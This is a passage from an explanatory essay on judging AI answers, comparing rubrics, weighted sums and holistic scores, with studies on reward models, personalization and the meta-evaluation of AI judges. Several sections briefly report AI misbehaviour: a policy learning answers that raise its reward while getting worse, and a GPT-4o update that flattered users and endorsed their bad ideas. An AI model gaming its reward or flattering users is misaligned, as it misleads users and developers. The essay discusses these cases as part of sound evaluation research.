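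Nagl proposes that law examiners who discover a defect in the rubric while grading issue a new version and regrade the earlier exams on the changed criteria. Nagl would also let them reserve a limited share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for merits such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw, as long as they give a written reason for awarding them. This accommodates Sadler's point that a list of criteria is never finished, while still requiring examiners to give reasons. AI developers could do the same between rounds of training, though the policy would already have learned from the defective rubric.

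### Experts against formulas

The best-known evidence against holistic judgment comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behavior and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, and experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent.

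Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas often beat experts even when every factor had the same weight. People were good at choosing which factors to consider, but they combined them inconsistently from one case to the next. This supports Scriven's advice to keep weights nearly equal, and it is a reason to doubt that the last step should be left to intuition.

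But these studies had a winner only because there was an outcome to predict, such as whether a prisoner reoffended. For the stroke question, a health service could perhaps record whether people who read an answer went to hospital, and a developer could test whether a formula or a doctor predicted this better. No similar record exists for how good an answer is overall. A formula that combines accuracy, tone and brevity into a verdict doesn't predict a later event, so there is no outcome to check it against.

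Some researchers have used people's overall judgments as the outcome to predict. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, and found that formulas predicted job performance more than 50 percent better. The measures of performance included supervisors' ratings, which are themselves evaluations. The result is useful to an employer who trusts those supervisors, but it doesn't show how the supervisors should weigh an employee's speed against care.

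Training also differs from prediction because the policy changes over hundreds of steps in response to the score, while a prisoner's age and record don't change in response to a formula. A weighted sum could therefore predict doctors' opinions of ordinary answers very well and still fail on the answers a policy learns to write to raise its score.

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare. For an AI judge, a bar covers the rare failures that the developer foresaw, such as telling the father to wait until Monday. Catching the ones that nobody foresaw requires a judge that looks at the whole answer. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to do so too often,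 which is one reason formulas outperform them.

### Two meanings of "holistic"

People call a judgment holistic when the judge has no list of criteria, or has a list but no rule for combining the results. The arguments so far apply differently to these two cases. Sadler objects mainly to relying on the list. The psychologists tested the combining rule, usually by giving the expert and the formula the same or nearly the same information. Stake rejects both a fixed list and a fixed rule.

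Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, varied both in one training experiment at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on medical and science prompts, with about 20,000 of each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. The rubrics had 7.5 items on average, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about treating a patient whose blood had become dangerously acidic, one essential item was to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and an optional item was to explain what one of the test results meant.

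For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. This continued for 300 steps. Gunjal and colleagues compared five ways of producing the score:

| Reward | What the judge has to go on | How the score is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | Only the prompt and answer | Judge gives 1 to 10 |
| Score against a reference | A good answer for comparison | Judge gives 1 to 10 |
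| Generic rubric | The same four criteria for every prompt | Equally weighted sum |
| Weighted sum | A rubric for the prompt | Sum with fixed weights |
| Overall score with rubric | A rubric for the prompt | Judge gives 1 to 10 |

The four generic criteria were that the answer be correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. In the weighted sum, an essential item counted 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a pitfall earned 0.9. An essential item outweighs an optional one by the same ratio as the referral outweighs a minor item in the stroke rubric, where answer B won.

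Giving an overall score with the rubric in view worked best. Compared with direct scoring, it improved the policy's HealthBench result by up to a relative 31 percent and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by up to a relative 7 percent. It also did slightly but consistently better than scoring against a reference answer. The generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

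The 31 percent gain comes from telling the judge what to look for, so it doesn't show that holistic judgment is better. The judge decides how to combine what it notices in both methods, and direct scoring is the more holistic of the two because the judge has only its own criteria. The comparison with the weighted sum does test the combining rule, since the same rubrics were used. The overall score again came out ahead. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially brittle and hard to tune, but they also consider them easier to interpret and leave the choice to developers.

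In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. This let them compare model-written rubrics with the ones physicians had written:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Score against a reference | 31.7% |
| Overall score, model-written rubric without a reference | 32.0% |
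| Overall score, model-written rubric with a reference | 35.9% |
| Overall score, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The differences among the last three rows suggest that a rubric works better when it contains expert knowledge, and that a reference answer can supply that knowledge about as well as physicians who write the criteria. Removing the labels for each item's importance didn't lower the score, which was 38.8 percent without them and 37.2 percent with them. Using only the essential items lowered it to 34.9 percent. Perhaps the judge could identify the most important items without the labels, or perhaps it made little use of the labels.

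The rubrics also improved judging outside training. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 good answers to health questions and had a model make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. With a rubric, judges of every size more often gave the original the higher score, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Why an overall score may work better

A judge that reads the whole rubric and answer doesn't have to reward every item separately, as a weighted sum does. If the answer tells the father to wait until Monday, the judge can give it 2 out of 10 and give the six minor items almost no weight. In effect, it can apply a bar that nobody wrote down. This would explain why one-score judging recovered part of the lost quality in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

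This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly. Switching from a weighted sum to an overall score also changes how the judge reads, since it no longer checks each item separately. The main medical result in *Rubrics as Rewards* is a HealthBench score, which measures how well answers cover physicians' detailed criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that score rose even as the answers became less appropriate. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so the policy may have partly learned to produce what that particular model scores highly.

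Under its prompt, the judge considers all the items "holistically" and returns a rating without reasons. A developer can read the rubric but can't see how the judge weighed the items against each other, or whether it weighed them the same way for the next answer. Scriven would recognize this drawback. Stake wouldn't be satisfied either, because nobody criticizes the judge's first impression. A developer could ask the judge for a draft verdict, have another model criticize it, and then ask for a final score. This would be closer to disciplined intuition but would take several times as many model calls.

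### How much detail helps a judge

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that rubrics help. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges increasingly detailed instructions and measured how well their scores correlated with people's. The texts came from eight datasets covering 34 criteria. With a generic prompt, the judges simply rated the quality of the response from 1 to 5. A more specific prompt named a criterion, such as "logicality", and the fullest also defined it and described what earned each score.

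| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Naming the criterion helped all four of these judges, but describing the levels added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. The pattern may still hold, because a definition of "fluent" adds nothing to what a strong model has already learned. Descriptions helped more with unusual tasks. On one set of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.27 with the criterion's name to 0.34 with the full description, and on a collection of reasoning problems it rose from 0.35 to 0.39.

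The rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment gave the judge specific information, such as the dose that an accurate answer would recommend, rather than a definition of "accuracy". A study of law exams that Nagl reviews fits this explanation. GPT-5 graded 205 students' answers on four final exams at American law schools. With an open prompt, its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the exam. With the professor's rubric, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.93. Scoring each rubric element separately, instead of judging the answer as a whole, brought no further improvement.

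There are exceptions on both sides. On some German law exams, the grading scheme and sample solution improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders but reduced GPT-5.1's. In RULERS, a locked checklist brought older models' essay marks much closer to human marks than simply reading the rubric did.

### Lawyers who scored and lawyers who compared

The strongest recent evidence for overall judgment comes from practicing lawyers. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. Then 51 attorneys judged the answers, scoring each one with a rubric written by legal experts on some tasks and picking the better of two answers on others.

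When comparing two answers, the attorneys picked the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring an answer with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, while a comparison took 1.9. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. The gap looks larger after pooling partly because pooling averages out individual mistakes, and partly because there are only three levels to order, so one swap between neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

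Length explains a good deal of the result. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker ones to reverse this and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66 percent of the advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the attorneys' success rate without the length effect would be about 56 percent, close to the rubrics' 54 percent. Some of the length may have been deserved, since careful legal analysis takes space, but a lawyer in a hurry may also mistake length for quality.

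The rubrics may also have measured which issues an answer covered more than how well it analyzed them. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, two answers from different levels got the same points. A checklist of the issues a memo should cover may not show that one memo analyzes them more deeply. Yang and colleagues, citing Sadler, suggest that experienced readers may recognize qualities they can't easily list. Nagl points out that real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that, whereas the answers in this study differed in every respect at once.

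The experiment also changed two things at once, because the attorneys who compared answers had no rubric and could see a second answer. People may simply find it easier to compare two things than to score one. On the American law exams, GPT-5 did no better comparing answers with the rubric in view than scoring them one at a time, but nobody seems to have run that test with the attorneys. Like the attorneys, all eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tried identified the intended level more often by comparing answers than by scoring them with the rubric.

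Designers of AI judges still disagree about whether to score answers holistically. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition in which some teams had the judge give an overall score and others had it score each criterion. One team scored about 20 criteria per question separately because it considered ties a major source of error in holistic judges. Ties also matter in GRPO training. If a judge can give only ten different scores to 16 answers, some of them must tie, and GRPO treats the tied answers as equally good. Another team that scored criteria separately found that reordering the rubric changed the scores far more than running the judge again did. It now averages the scores from the original order and the reverse.

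### The objection to scoring language at all

In *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026), Minh Hua, who works at Scale AI, and Rita Raley, a professor of English, object to any single number, whether a person or a machine produces it. They use "optimization culture" to mean the assumption that value consists only of measurable improvement along preset lines. They argue that a procedure can measure how improbable a sentence is but can't determine whether the sentence is a mistake or an invention.

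Hua and Raley's main example is a story that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote about four-horned unicorns in the Andes. In April 2026 they gave the same opening to Claude Opus 4.7, which replied that unicorns are mythological and there is no evidence they exist. They claim that the mathematics of alignment can't distinguish an invented unicorn from an invented legal citation, so developers end up suppressing both. They add that nobody can argue with a reward model the way people argued, sometimes successfully, with the schoolteachers and editors who used to enforce standards of good writing.

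The claim about unicorns and citations is overstated. A reward model scores an answer in light of its prompt, and a rubric for a short story needn't penalize invention. The reply about mythology may only show that the model misread the request. Hua and Raley make a stronger argument about work that changes people's idea of what is good. A judge trained on past verdicts will tend to mark such work down, as many human critics have. Critics can change their minds when shown what they missed, but the judge in a training run keeps giving the same verdict until a developer replaces it.

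They also draw on a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave creativity tests to 22 language models. When answers were judged one at a time, the models did as well as people, but their answers resembled one another much more closely than people's did. Telling the models to be original and bold, and offering them a $200 prize, raised their individual scores but didn't make their answers more varied. A judge that looks at one answer at a time can't detect this similarity, however sensitive it is, because detecting it requires comparing answers.

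This criticism applies to an overall 1-to-10 score as much as to a weighted sum, so it doesn't favor the holistic judging that did well in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Hua and Raley also don't want a better measure of originality, because they think turning it into a target would defeat the purpose. They accept that optimization works where someone can check success, as in the search for a new algorithm. The stroke question is closer to that search than to writing a poem, because most people would agree on what the answer has to achieve.

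### Which tasks favor which method

The psychologists' results favor a formula when there is an outcome to predict and enough past cases to learn from. A hospital that knows which patients later had strokes should test a formula for assessing urgency before it relies on anyone's overall impression. Those results don't settle whether a formula is also better for judging how well advice is written.

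For training on open-ended questions with specific requirements, the best-supported method at present is to write criteria for each prompt, show them to the judge, and have it give one overall score. The evidence comes mostly from small models and from medicine, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the answers were still much less appropriate after training with this method than before. Adding a cutoff for the one or two most serious failures, such as telling the father to wait, would make sense, although neither training experiment tried that combination.

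An expert choosing the best of several drafts can do so more quickly, and may well do so more accurately, by comparing them whole than by scoring them, but should be careful not to be swayed by length. A comparison is much less useful to a student who wants to know why they failed an exam. Nagl recommends grading exams against stated criteria, even though comparisons may rank the answers better, because students are entitled to reasons and need a way to contest the result. A developer who wants to know what to improve in a model also needs the result on each criterion, for the same reason that Park and Han looked at more than the essays' total scores.

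The case for criteria fixed in advance is weakest in fiction and poetry. Two AI models judged writing to be better after rubric training, but they may share the tastes that Hua and Raley complain about. Testing this would require human readers who see many pieces from the same policy, because a policy could write ten good stories about a lighthouse keeper and a reader who saw only one wouldn't notice the repetition.

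## Merit, worth and whose values count

The same answer can be good for one reader and useless to another, and a single score doesn't show which reader the judge had in mind. Suppose the daughter gets a third answer, 900 words long and written for a neurologist. It identifies a possible transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain. It compares methods of estimating the risk of a stroke in the next few days, discusses which scans to order, and mentions in the sixth paragraph that the patient needs assessment today. The answer is entirely correct, and a junior doctor would find it useful, but the daughter might stop reading before she learns that the patient needs to be seen today.

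The answer has the same merit in both cases, but it is worth much more to the doctor. The American evaluation theorists Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln developed this distinction in a 1980 paper, which Bauer (2019) quotes at length in *Quão ‘bom’ é suficiente?*. They considered judgments of merit fairly stable and expected people to agree more about the criteria for merit than about those for worth. Criteria for worth can shift quickly with economic or social conditions, and they depend on values that can differ widely between and within groups.

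Worth also depends on cost. A team of AI agents might use ten dollars of computing to research which eight-dollar kettle to buy. The extra research may improve the recommendation, but no buyer should pay for it. Ten dollars would be a low price for a more reliable answer about a possible stroke.

Bauer adds that a program can have merit without worth but can't have worth without merit, because a program that does its job badly can't meet anyone's needs. This is true of the Monday answer, which is no use to anyone in the father's position. The claim is less convincing when merit and worth are treated as matters of degree, because the original two-sentence answer is thin as medical writing, yet the daughter is better off with it than with the neurologist's 900 words.

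Merit and worth are harder to separate for answers than for watches, because people write answers for someone. If we are evaluating "an answer to a frightened daughter's question", then plain language is part of its merit. Guba and Lincoln themselves called the division arbitrary, since merit and worth are both parts of value, but it remains useful because the two require different evidence. Someone who knows the subject can reach a verdict that would be the same whoever had asked the question, but when the verdict depends on who asked, the judge needs to know something about that person.

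### How one number mixes the two

An annotator who picks the better of two answers may be responding to accuracy, or to how well an answer suits someone with the annotator's own education and patience. The record is the same either way. Suppose annotators compare the neurologist's answer with the short one, and the question gives no hint of who is asking. Clinicians prefer the long answer by 3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, so 95 percent of them choose it. Other people prefer the short one by 3 points, so only 5 percent choose the long one. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices then learns a gap that depends on who did the work:

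| Share of annotators who are clinicians | Choose the long answer | Learned gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 32% | −0.76 |

None of these gaps describes any annotator's view. The gap of zero is especially misleading, because the model would also learn it if everyone found the two answers equally good.

One response is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores as well as an average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. A developer could use a large spread as a sign that people disagree about an answer, but couldn't tell from it who likes the answer or why.

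### What annotators' disagreement means

Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise that will average out, while many critics say it reflects real differences in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that both can be wrong about a particular record, because an annotator may have a firm preference, a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, or none at all.

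A small check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supports this. Participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive from assistants that could draw on stored information about the user. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. But if people contradict themselves this often, some of the disagreement between people can't come from different values. The researchers found "slightly better" judgments so inconsistent that they tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better.

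Doctors' disagreements seem to have another source. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes doctors' verdicts on the same answers in OpenAI's health test. The identity of the doctor explained only 2.4 percent of the variation, which suggests that the disagreement doesn't come mainly from some doctors being stricter than others. The criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the other 81.8 percent depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference.

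Missing information accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Still, the finding suggests that some doctors disagree because they make different assumptions about the patient. One might assume that the father lives ten minutes from a hospital, and another that he lives alone in the mountains. Asking where he lives would be better than hiring a third doctor to break the tie.

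*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that may have more than one right answer. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written answers to 107 questions where people's backgrounds might affect their views. Each question had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges. On those questions, a system that keeps only one winning answer would discard at least one other that most of the judges accepted.

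Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different cultural and historical outlooks support different answers. The 79 percent is weak evidence for that, because the judges accepted 65 percent of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of the questions would still have had two or more majority winners. The judges' written reasons are better evidence, since some rejected winners rested on a coherent local or practical view. The experiment does show that a forced choice would have hidden how many losing answers were good enough.

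### Reward models for particular users

If worth varies from person to person, a developer can try to score answers for each user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test that comes close to separating merit from worth, though they don't use those terms. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of about five things that this user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human raters then marked both from 1 to 5. The ranges cover the three subjects:

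| | Follows the user's list | Avoids the user's list |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The answers in the last column are good by general standards, but they leave out what the person asking cared about. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the higher score to the answer that follows the list. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash acting as a judge, was right 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Five reward models fine-tuned on personal preference data were right only 49 to 68 percent of the time.

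These results are weaker evidence about the reward models' ability to personalize than they seem, because in the main comparison the models were given no information about the user. The models probably did better than chance because the personal lists overlap with what most people want, and because the answers that avoided the items on those lists were slightly worse in general.

Ma and colleagues then supplied up to ten items from each user's history. Pasting them into the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When another model first turned the history into an explicit list of what the user probably wanted, and the reward model received that list instead, accuracy returned to about its earlier level and often exceeded it. Here too, a judge seems to do better when it is given criteria than when it has to infer them from raw material.

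Other researchers learn such lists directly. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives a rubric from a user's past behavior, then trains the rubric-writing system to tell the user's own writing from AI versions. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, use personal rubrics to train the model that writes the answers. Only a "teacher" model is given the rubric. A "student" model writes an answer, and training moves its next-word probabilities toward the teacher's, so that it learns to cover what the user wants without being given the rubric.

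A developer with little data about individual users may prefer to work with groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests finding clusters of users with similar preferences, then asking each new user a few well-chosen questions to assign them to a cluster. This needs less data, but the guesses about each user are cruder. A system that puts the daughter in a cluster of "worried relatives" will simplify its answer even if she is a neurologist.

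Predicting how people will rate personalized answers is still difficult. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained for this task reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, roughly the same as stronger AI judges such as GPT-5.4. Trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately. The paper concludes that, ideally, the user should be the judge.

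### Who should judge a program

Evaluators have argued for decades about who should make the final judgment about a program. MacDonald arranges their positions along a continuum that Marvin Alkin and colleagues proposed, from the evaluator alone to the stakeholders alone. Stakeholders are the people with something to gain or lose from the program, such as a clinic's patients, staff and funders.

Scriven leaves the verdict to the evaluator, so that nobody with an interest in the result can influence it. Evaluators who run randomized trials also keep the verdict for themselves, because they expect the experiment to give an unbiased estimate of the program's effect. Ernest House and Kenneth Howe want stakeholders to discuss the program at length, but they too leave the verdict to the evaluator, because they worry that powerful groups will dominate the discussion.

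Other evaluators often write a rubric with the people a program serves, who help define what good performance looks like where they live. Alkin goes further and has stakeholders draw the conclusions. Before collecting any data, he shows them invented results and asks what they would conclude. The advantage is that they commit to a standard before they know whether the program will meet it.

Guba and Lincoln (2001), in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*, make the evaluator a mediator. The evaluator looks for everyone with a stake, including a program's "victims" and people who would rather go unnoticed, and trains those who lack the background to interpret the information. The members of each group negotiate among themselves, and then the groups negotiate with each other. The final report includes a judgment only if the relevant stakeholders agree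 to it. At the far end of the continuum, the evaluator only hands over the data because, on this view, a program's value depends on who is looking at it.

Guba and Lincoln base their method on the claim that there is no objective truth, only accounts that are more or less informed. That is hard to accept for the stroke question, because negotiation among patients, relatives and hospital managers cannot make the father's symptoms less dangerous. They could reply that a properly informed group would listen to doctors. It probably would, but its answer would then rest on the medical evidence, and the group's agreement would add little. Negotiation is better suited to questions of worth, such as whether a clinic should open in the evenings or spend the money on a second nurse.

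Davidson's position depends on the case. As MacDonald reports, she asks whose expertise is needed to get the reasoning right, whose involvement would make the findings believable, who will use them, who has a right to take part, and at which stages involving people is worthwhile. The answers can differ from step to step. For a health chatbot, doctors might set the standard for urgency, while patients decide what counts as a clear explanation. In training, both groups can influence the verdicts mainly when developers write the criteria and choose the examples.

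### Whose criteria an AI judge should apply

AI developers already draw on several groups but seldom specify what each is entitled to decide. The following division of labor is an inference from the evaluators' debate.

Crowd annotators are good judges of how an answer reads. If most of them can't find the instruction to go to hospital in an answer about stroke symptoms, the answer is unclear, even if a neurologist disagrees. They can also settle matters of taste for people like themselves. But they have no special authority on strokes, and annotators from one country can't settle what readers in another will find polite.

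Physicians can say how urgent the symptoms are and which claims are false. They have less authority on what a patient should care about. If the father were 95 and had decided long ago that he never wanted to go to a hospital again, a doctor could explain the risks, but the decision would be the father's.

Developers also write down principles of their own. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution that describes the values and character it wants them to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules take priority over those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions take priority over the user's. Users can change some defaults, such as the style of an answer. This resembles the distinction between merit and worth, since some requirements apply to everyone and others depend on what the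 user wants.

A published document of this kind can establish what the company has committed itself to, so that outsiders can point out when a model falls short. It can also set priorities that someone has to fix in advance, but it can't show that the commitments are the right ones. Schuster and Kilov object that a written list of principles lacks legitimacy where people reasonably disagree, and this objection applies to both documents.

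Public input is one way to answer that objection. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, then trained a model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to compare answers on contested subjects, and revised parts of the Model Spec in response. Giving people a say matters most in deciding what a model should do by default on subjects that divide them, but a vote can't settle factual questions, such as whether symptoms that clear up can still be a warning.

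Even on questions of value, counting votes may not yield one answer. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 percent supported keeping privileges for the Malay and indigenous majority and 48 percent wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malays, 73 percent supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Training a model to take the side with 49 percent would be hard to defend to the other half. Both halves might accept the criterion that the model should explain each position fairly.

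Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, wants evaluators to report such distributions instead of a single verdict. Her method compares how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a survey question with how people in different countries answered it. On a question about having homosexual neighbors, the answers of PaLM, an older Google model, were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. This is useful to know before deploying the model, but somebody still has to decide which answers it ought to give. Johnson deliberately leaves that decision out of her method because she wants evaluation to reveal values without prescribing them.

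### Whether scoring worth rewards flattery

If the reward measures an answer's worth to the user by the user's approval, a policy can get a higher reward by telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signals that had limited flattery.

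Evaluators can reply that worth depends on what people need, which may not be what they want. The daughter wants to hear that her father is fine, but she needs to know that he may not be. Scriven already takes his criteria from needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject preferences as the target for a general-purpose assistant, partly because a person's preferences change over time and between contexts.

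The reply works, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what people need. That decision also has to take account of what people want, because needs depend on purposes. A man who plans to spend his savings on publishing his novel needs to hear that the middle third drags. If he wrote it only to amuse his grandchildren, he may need no more than help with the spelling. Only he can say which purpose he has, and a judge that substituted its own assumption would be as much at fault as one that flattered him.

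Rubrics learned from a user's history have the opposite weakness. The history is mostly evidence of what the user wants, so if the daughter has always preferred soothing replies, she may get another on the morning when it could do serious harm.

A developer could guard against this with the bars that evaluators use. The judge would first check accuracy and safety without seeing the user's tastes, and reject any answer that failed. It would then use the personal rubric to choose among the rest, where much can still differ, including length, tone and the amount of medical vocabulary. The test by Ma and colleagues can't show whether this would work, because both answers in each pair are accurate. It would need pairs in which the user would prefer the inaccurate answer.

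## Evaluating the reward model or judge itself

A developer who has chosen the criteria, set the thresholds and decided whose values count still doesn't know whether the judge applies them properly. Evaluators use the term meta-evaluation for evaluating an evaluation or an evaluator. Their best-known criteria for doing this are the Program Evaluation Standards, published by a coalition of North American professional associations. The third edition, from 2011, has 30 standards in five groups: utility, feasibility, propriety, accuracy and accountability. The coalition wrote them for studies of schools and social programs, so applying them to an AI judge takes some interpretation.

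Utility means an evaluation serves the people who use it. A score of 0.57 for an answer about stroke symptoms may be enough for a training algorithm. But a team deciding whether to release a health chatbot needs to know which kinds of questions the chatbot gets wrong, so the same judge could meet the utility standard for training but not for the release decision.

AI judges do well on feasibility, which covers cost and practicality, because they can read every answer in a training run and a panel of doctors could not. An assessment of feasibility should also include the cost of checking the judge. Propriety covers fairness, legality and conflicts of interest. A company that ranks its own chatbot with a judge built from the same model has a conflict of interest and should at least disclose it.

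Under the accuracy standards, an evaluation should have valid and reliable information, sound analysis and explicit reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Accountability means documenting the evaluation and having both the evaluators and outsiders check it. For an AI judge, the documentation would include the prompt, the rubric, the model version and the formula that combines the verdicts.

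### Agreement with human labels

AI researchers have worked mainly on accuracy, and usually test it by counting how often a judge agrees with people. They give the reward model pairs of answers it didn't see in training and check how often it scores the answer people marked as better above the other. RewardBench, the best-known collection, has 2,985 such pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. In most of its successor, RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four. RewardBench 2 reports that models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first version.

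The first version of RewardBench has become easy for strong models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges agreed with RewardBench's labels 83 to 96 percent of the time. The researchers also used MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

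Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters a judge because some of it is luck. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge agrees with the labels on 95.6 percent of pairs and guessing would agree on 50 percent, kappa is 0.91. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows kappa for six of the judges, along with a measure of position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first departs from one half:

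| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.192 |

Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. One reason is that all 21 had similar kappas on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. The benchmarks also measure different skills, and a judge can be good at predicting which chatbot answer people like but bad at spotting a wrong proof. A developer who picked a judge for its rank on one benchmark could easily end up with a bad judge for another purpose.

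On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement among three possible labels (A, B or a tie), but chance agreement of one third would be too low to explain it. At that rate, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, while the judges with about that much agreement had a kappa close to 0.5.

Ties are a more likely explanation for the gap. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. Suppose people called a fifth of the pairs ties, and a judge never did. Its agreement over all the pairs would be about 68 percent, and its kappa about 0.47. If this is right, the gap comes less from chance agreement than from judges picking a winner where people saw none. A policy trained on those judgments learns from differences that people don't think exist.

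### Labels that share the judge's faults

Correcting for chance doesn't fix wrong labels. Suppose annotators tend to choose soothing answers over better ones, and a reward model learns this preference from 90 percent of their choices. If the developer tests the model on the other 10 percent, it will score well because the test labels contain the same preference. The developer couldn't detect the bias from that score.

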